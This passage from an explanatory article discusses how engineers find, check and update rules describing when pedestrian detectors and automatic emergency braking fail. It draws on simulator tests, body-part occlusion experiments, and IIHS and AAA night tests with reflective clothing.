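In the confounding example, photographs without recorded distances would produce the rule "if night, then missed". A simulator that picks the hour and the distance independently would show the same miss rate by night and by day. The two sets of rules would disagree, and the synthetic set would describe the detector correctly. Synthetic images can also reveal a new rule when the real images contain few examples of a condition, such as the very dark scenes that Pais and colleagues had to create artificially.

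A rule extracted from synthetic data is wrong about real streets if it depends on a flaw in the rendering. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* proposes repeating tests in other simulators, which can expose such flaws. Repeating tests can't expose the impossible tasks that Jodat and colleagues studied, such as making an autopilot climb with its nose pointing down, because the autopilot will fail in every simulator.

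The disagreement may also come from the rule learner itself. Rule learners often pick different rules when the data change slightly, so engineers should first split the real images in half, learn rules from each half and see how much those rules differ. Narteni's thesis offers three measures for such comparisons. Two compare the wording of the rules, and the third measures how much the regions they cover overlap. Comparing wording alone can mislead, since "far away" and "fewer than 40 pixels tall" may cover nearly the same people.

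The most useful check is to apply the synthetic rule to the real images. Suppose the rule has a precision of 60% on synthetic images and the detector misses 10% of real people overall. If 100 real people satisfy the rule and the detector missed 12 of them, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 7% to 20%, far below 60%, so the rule doesn't carry over. If only three real people satisfy it and the detector missed one, the interval is about 6% to 79%. This is too wide to rule anything out, and testing the rule requires photographing more people in those conditions.

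### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention test changes one attribute and leaves everything else the same. Fahmy and colleagues approximate this with near-identical successes, which they find by searching for pairs of similar images, but an image editor or a simulator can produce the pairs directly. In the drone example from Narteni and colleagues, the copy of the photograph was both darker and noisier. Telling which change was responsible, or whether it took both, would require two more copies, one only darker and one only noisier.

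In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot ran a test of this kind on body parts, using drone videos of pedestrians on university campuses and a detector trained on photographs of crowds. In each frame, they covered one body part of every annotated person with a patch of that area's average colour, then ran the detector again with a score cut-off of 0.3.

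| Covered part | Average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 57.4% | 90.3% |
| Head (top eighth) | 82.0% | 55.1% | 87.5% |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.8% | 54.5% | 86.3% |
| Lower body (bottom half) | 68.4% | 49.7% | 80.5% |
| Upper body (top half) | 35.3% | 30.2% | 60.0% |

The average precision is higher than the recall, which is normally impossible at the same cut-off, so the two columns probably come from different calculations. However, the order is the same in both.

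Galdi and Giot also made heat maps, which highlighted the legs. But covering the legs lowered recall by only 3 points, while covering the upper half of the body lowered it by 27, so the heat maps would have misled anyone who used them to predict which covered part would do the most damage. A larger patch hides more, so it is fairer to compare the upper half with the lower half, which lowered recall by only 8 points when covered.

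Part of the drop may come from the labelling. When a person's upper half is covered, the detector may draw a box around the visible legs, which overlaps the annotated full-body box by only about half. Consistent with this, false boxes rise from about 6 to about 20 per 100 people, so up to 14 of the 27 lost hits could be people the detector found but boxed badly.

The patches also look unnatural, so the detector may react to the smooth rectangle as well as to the hidden torso. Critics raise the same objection to interventional Shapley values. More realistic patches, such as a car door or a hedge, would reduce the problem.

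This result differs from that of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who found that on city streets a hidden lower-body joint raised the miss rate more than a hidden upper-body joint. Different detectors and camera angles could explain the difference, and so could confounding. Parked cars often hide people's legs, and someone behind a parked car may also be farther away or hidden in other ways. Covering the same body parts in the street photographs would show which explanation is right.

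### Reflective clothing on a test track

Engineers can also intervene in the physical world. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did this to test automatic emergency braking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night. The mannequin crossed from either side of the road, under street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux (20 lux is the federal recommendation for crossings). It wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

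That makes 24 combinations. The team added two more with black clothing and high beams, and ran every combination up to three times. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed with low beams, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

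| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
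| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Because the researchers chose the light and the clothes, distance and traffic can't explain the differences. Under 20 lux, the Mazda reduced its speed by 84% for a mannequin in black, but didn't slow down at all when the same black clothes had strips. The rule "if dark, then missed" is a poor summary of these results. More light helped the Honda when the mannequin wore black or white, but made no difference with the jacket or the strips.

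The table also helps to show whether the failures come from the cars or from the world. The strips make people easier for human drivers to recognise, and the Subaru stopped for the mannequin wearing them in every run but one, so the mannequin could be detected. But all three cars use cameras and two also have radar, so the Subaru's success doesn't prove that better software alone would fix the other two.

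Kidd and Spivey don't know why the strips caused trouble. They suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human figure. They compared only a few runs of a few cars and did no significance tests. The strips were also on black cloth, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow.

The American motoring association AAA tested such clothing later that year. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports five runs per condition at 40 km/h, with a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met the standard for road workers. The table shows how often each car avoided the mannequin.

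| Car | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility clothes | Day, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Across all four cars, the clothing made almost no difference at night (12 of 20 against 13 of 20), so a rule learned from the pooled runs would leave clothing out. For the Accord alone, the high-visibility clothes look harmful because successes fell from two to none, but with only five runs, chance would produce that drop 22% of the time even if the clothes had no effect. The difference between day and night is much clearer. The Accord avoided the mannequin in high-visibility clothes in all five runs by day and in none at night, which would happen by chance about once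 in 250 such experiments.

These tests measure the whole braking system, so a collision does not necessarily mean that the detector missed the person. In daylight, the Tesla hit the mannequin in ordinary clothes in two of five runs. It issued a warning each time, so it must have detected something, but it never braked. Rules learned with "hit" as the outcome would describe the braking decision as well as the detector.

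Test results also depend on the conditions chosen. The CR-V had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the institute's earlier night test, in which the mannequins always wore black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that using a standard mannequin may encourage manufacturers to design for it. The rating was accurate for the standard clothes, but buyers could infer little from it about how the car would respond to a jogger in a reflective jacket.

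### How retraining makes a rule obsolete

AAA also ran its night test with ordinary clothes in 2019, on older versions of the same four cars. All 16 runs ended in a collision at about full speed, so "if night, then hit" had a precision of 100%. In the newer cars, its precision was 40% overall, 80% for the Malibu and zero for the Camry. Manufacturers had changed both sensors and software in the meantime, and AAA's test doesn't separate their effects.

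Publishing a failure rule can prompt a manufacturer to fix the failure, which makes the rule false. According to Streetsblog's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people in reflective garb* (2025), Honda said after the IIHS test that it would study the results to improve future models. If it succeeds, "if reflective strips, then not detected" will be true of the 2023 CR-V and false of its successor. A rule that describes the world lasts longer. For example, a camera receives little light from a person in the dark whatever software processes the image, although a better sensor can make that matter less.

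Retraining can also change which rule engineers need. The invented detector missed 48 of 80 small people in dark images and 52 of the other 920 people. Suppose engineers add photographs of small people in the dark, and the detector now misses 8 of the 80 and performs as before on everyone else. The precision of "small and dark" falls from 60% to 10%, and its recall from 48% to 13%. The group missed most often is now small people in bright images, at 18%. An alarm that still uses the old rule would sound for small people in dark images but not for those in bright ones.

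Updating the rules for a retrained detector takes less work than finding them the first time. The photographs, annotations and attributes stay the same, so engineers only have to run the new detector, replace the outcome column and repeat the search. But they need new images for the final test if they used the old ones to help decide what to retrain on.
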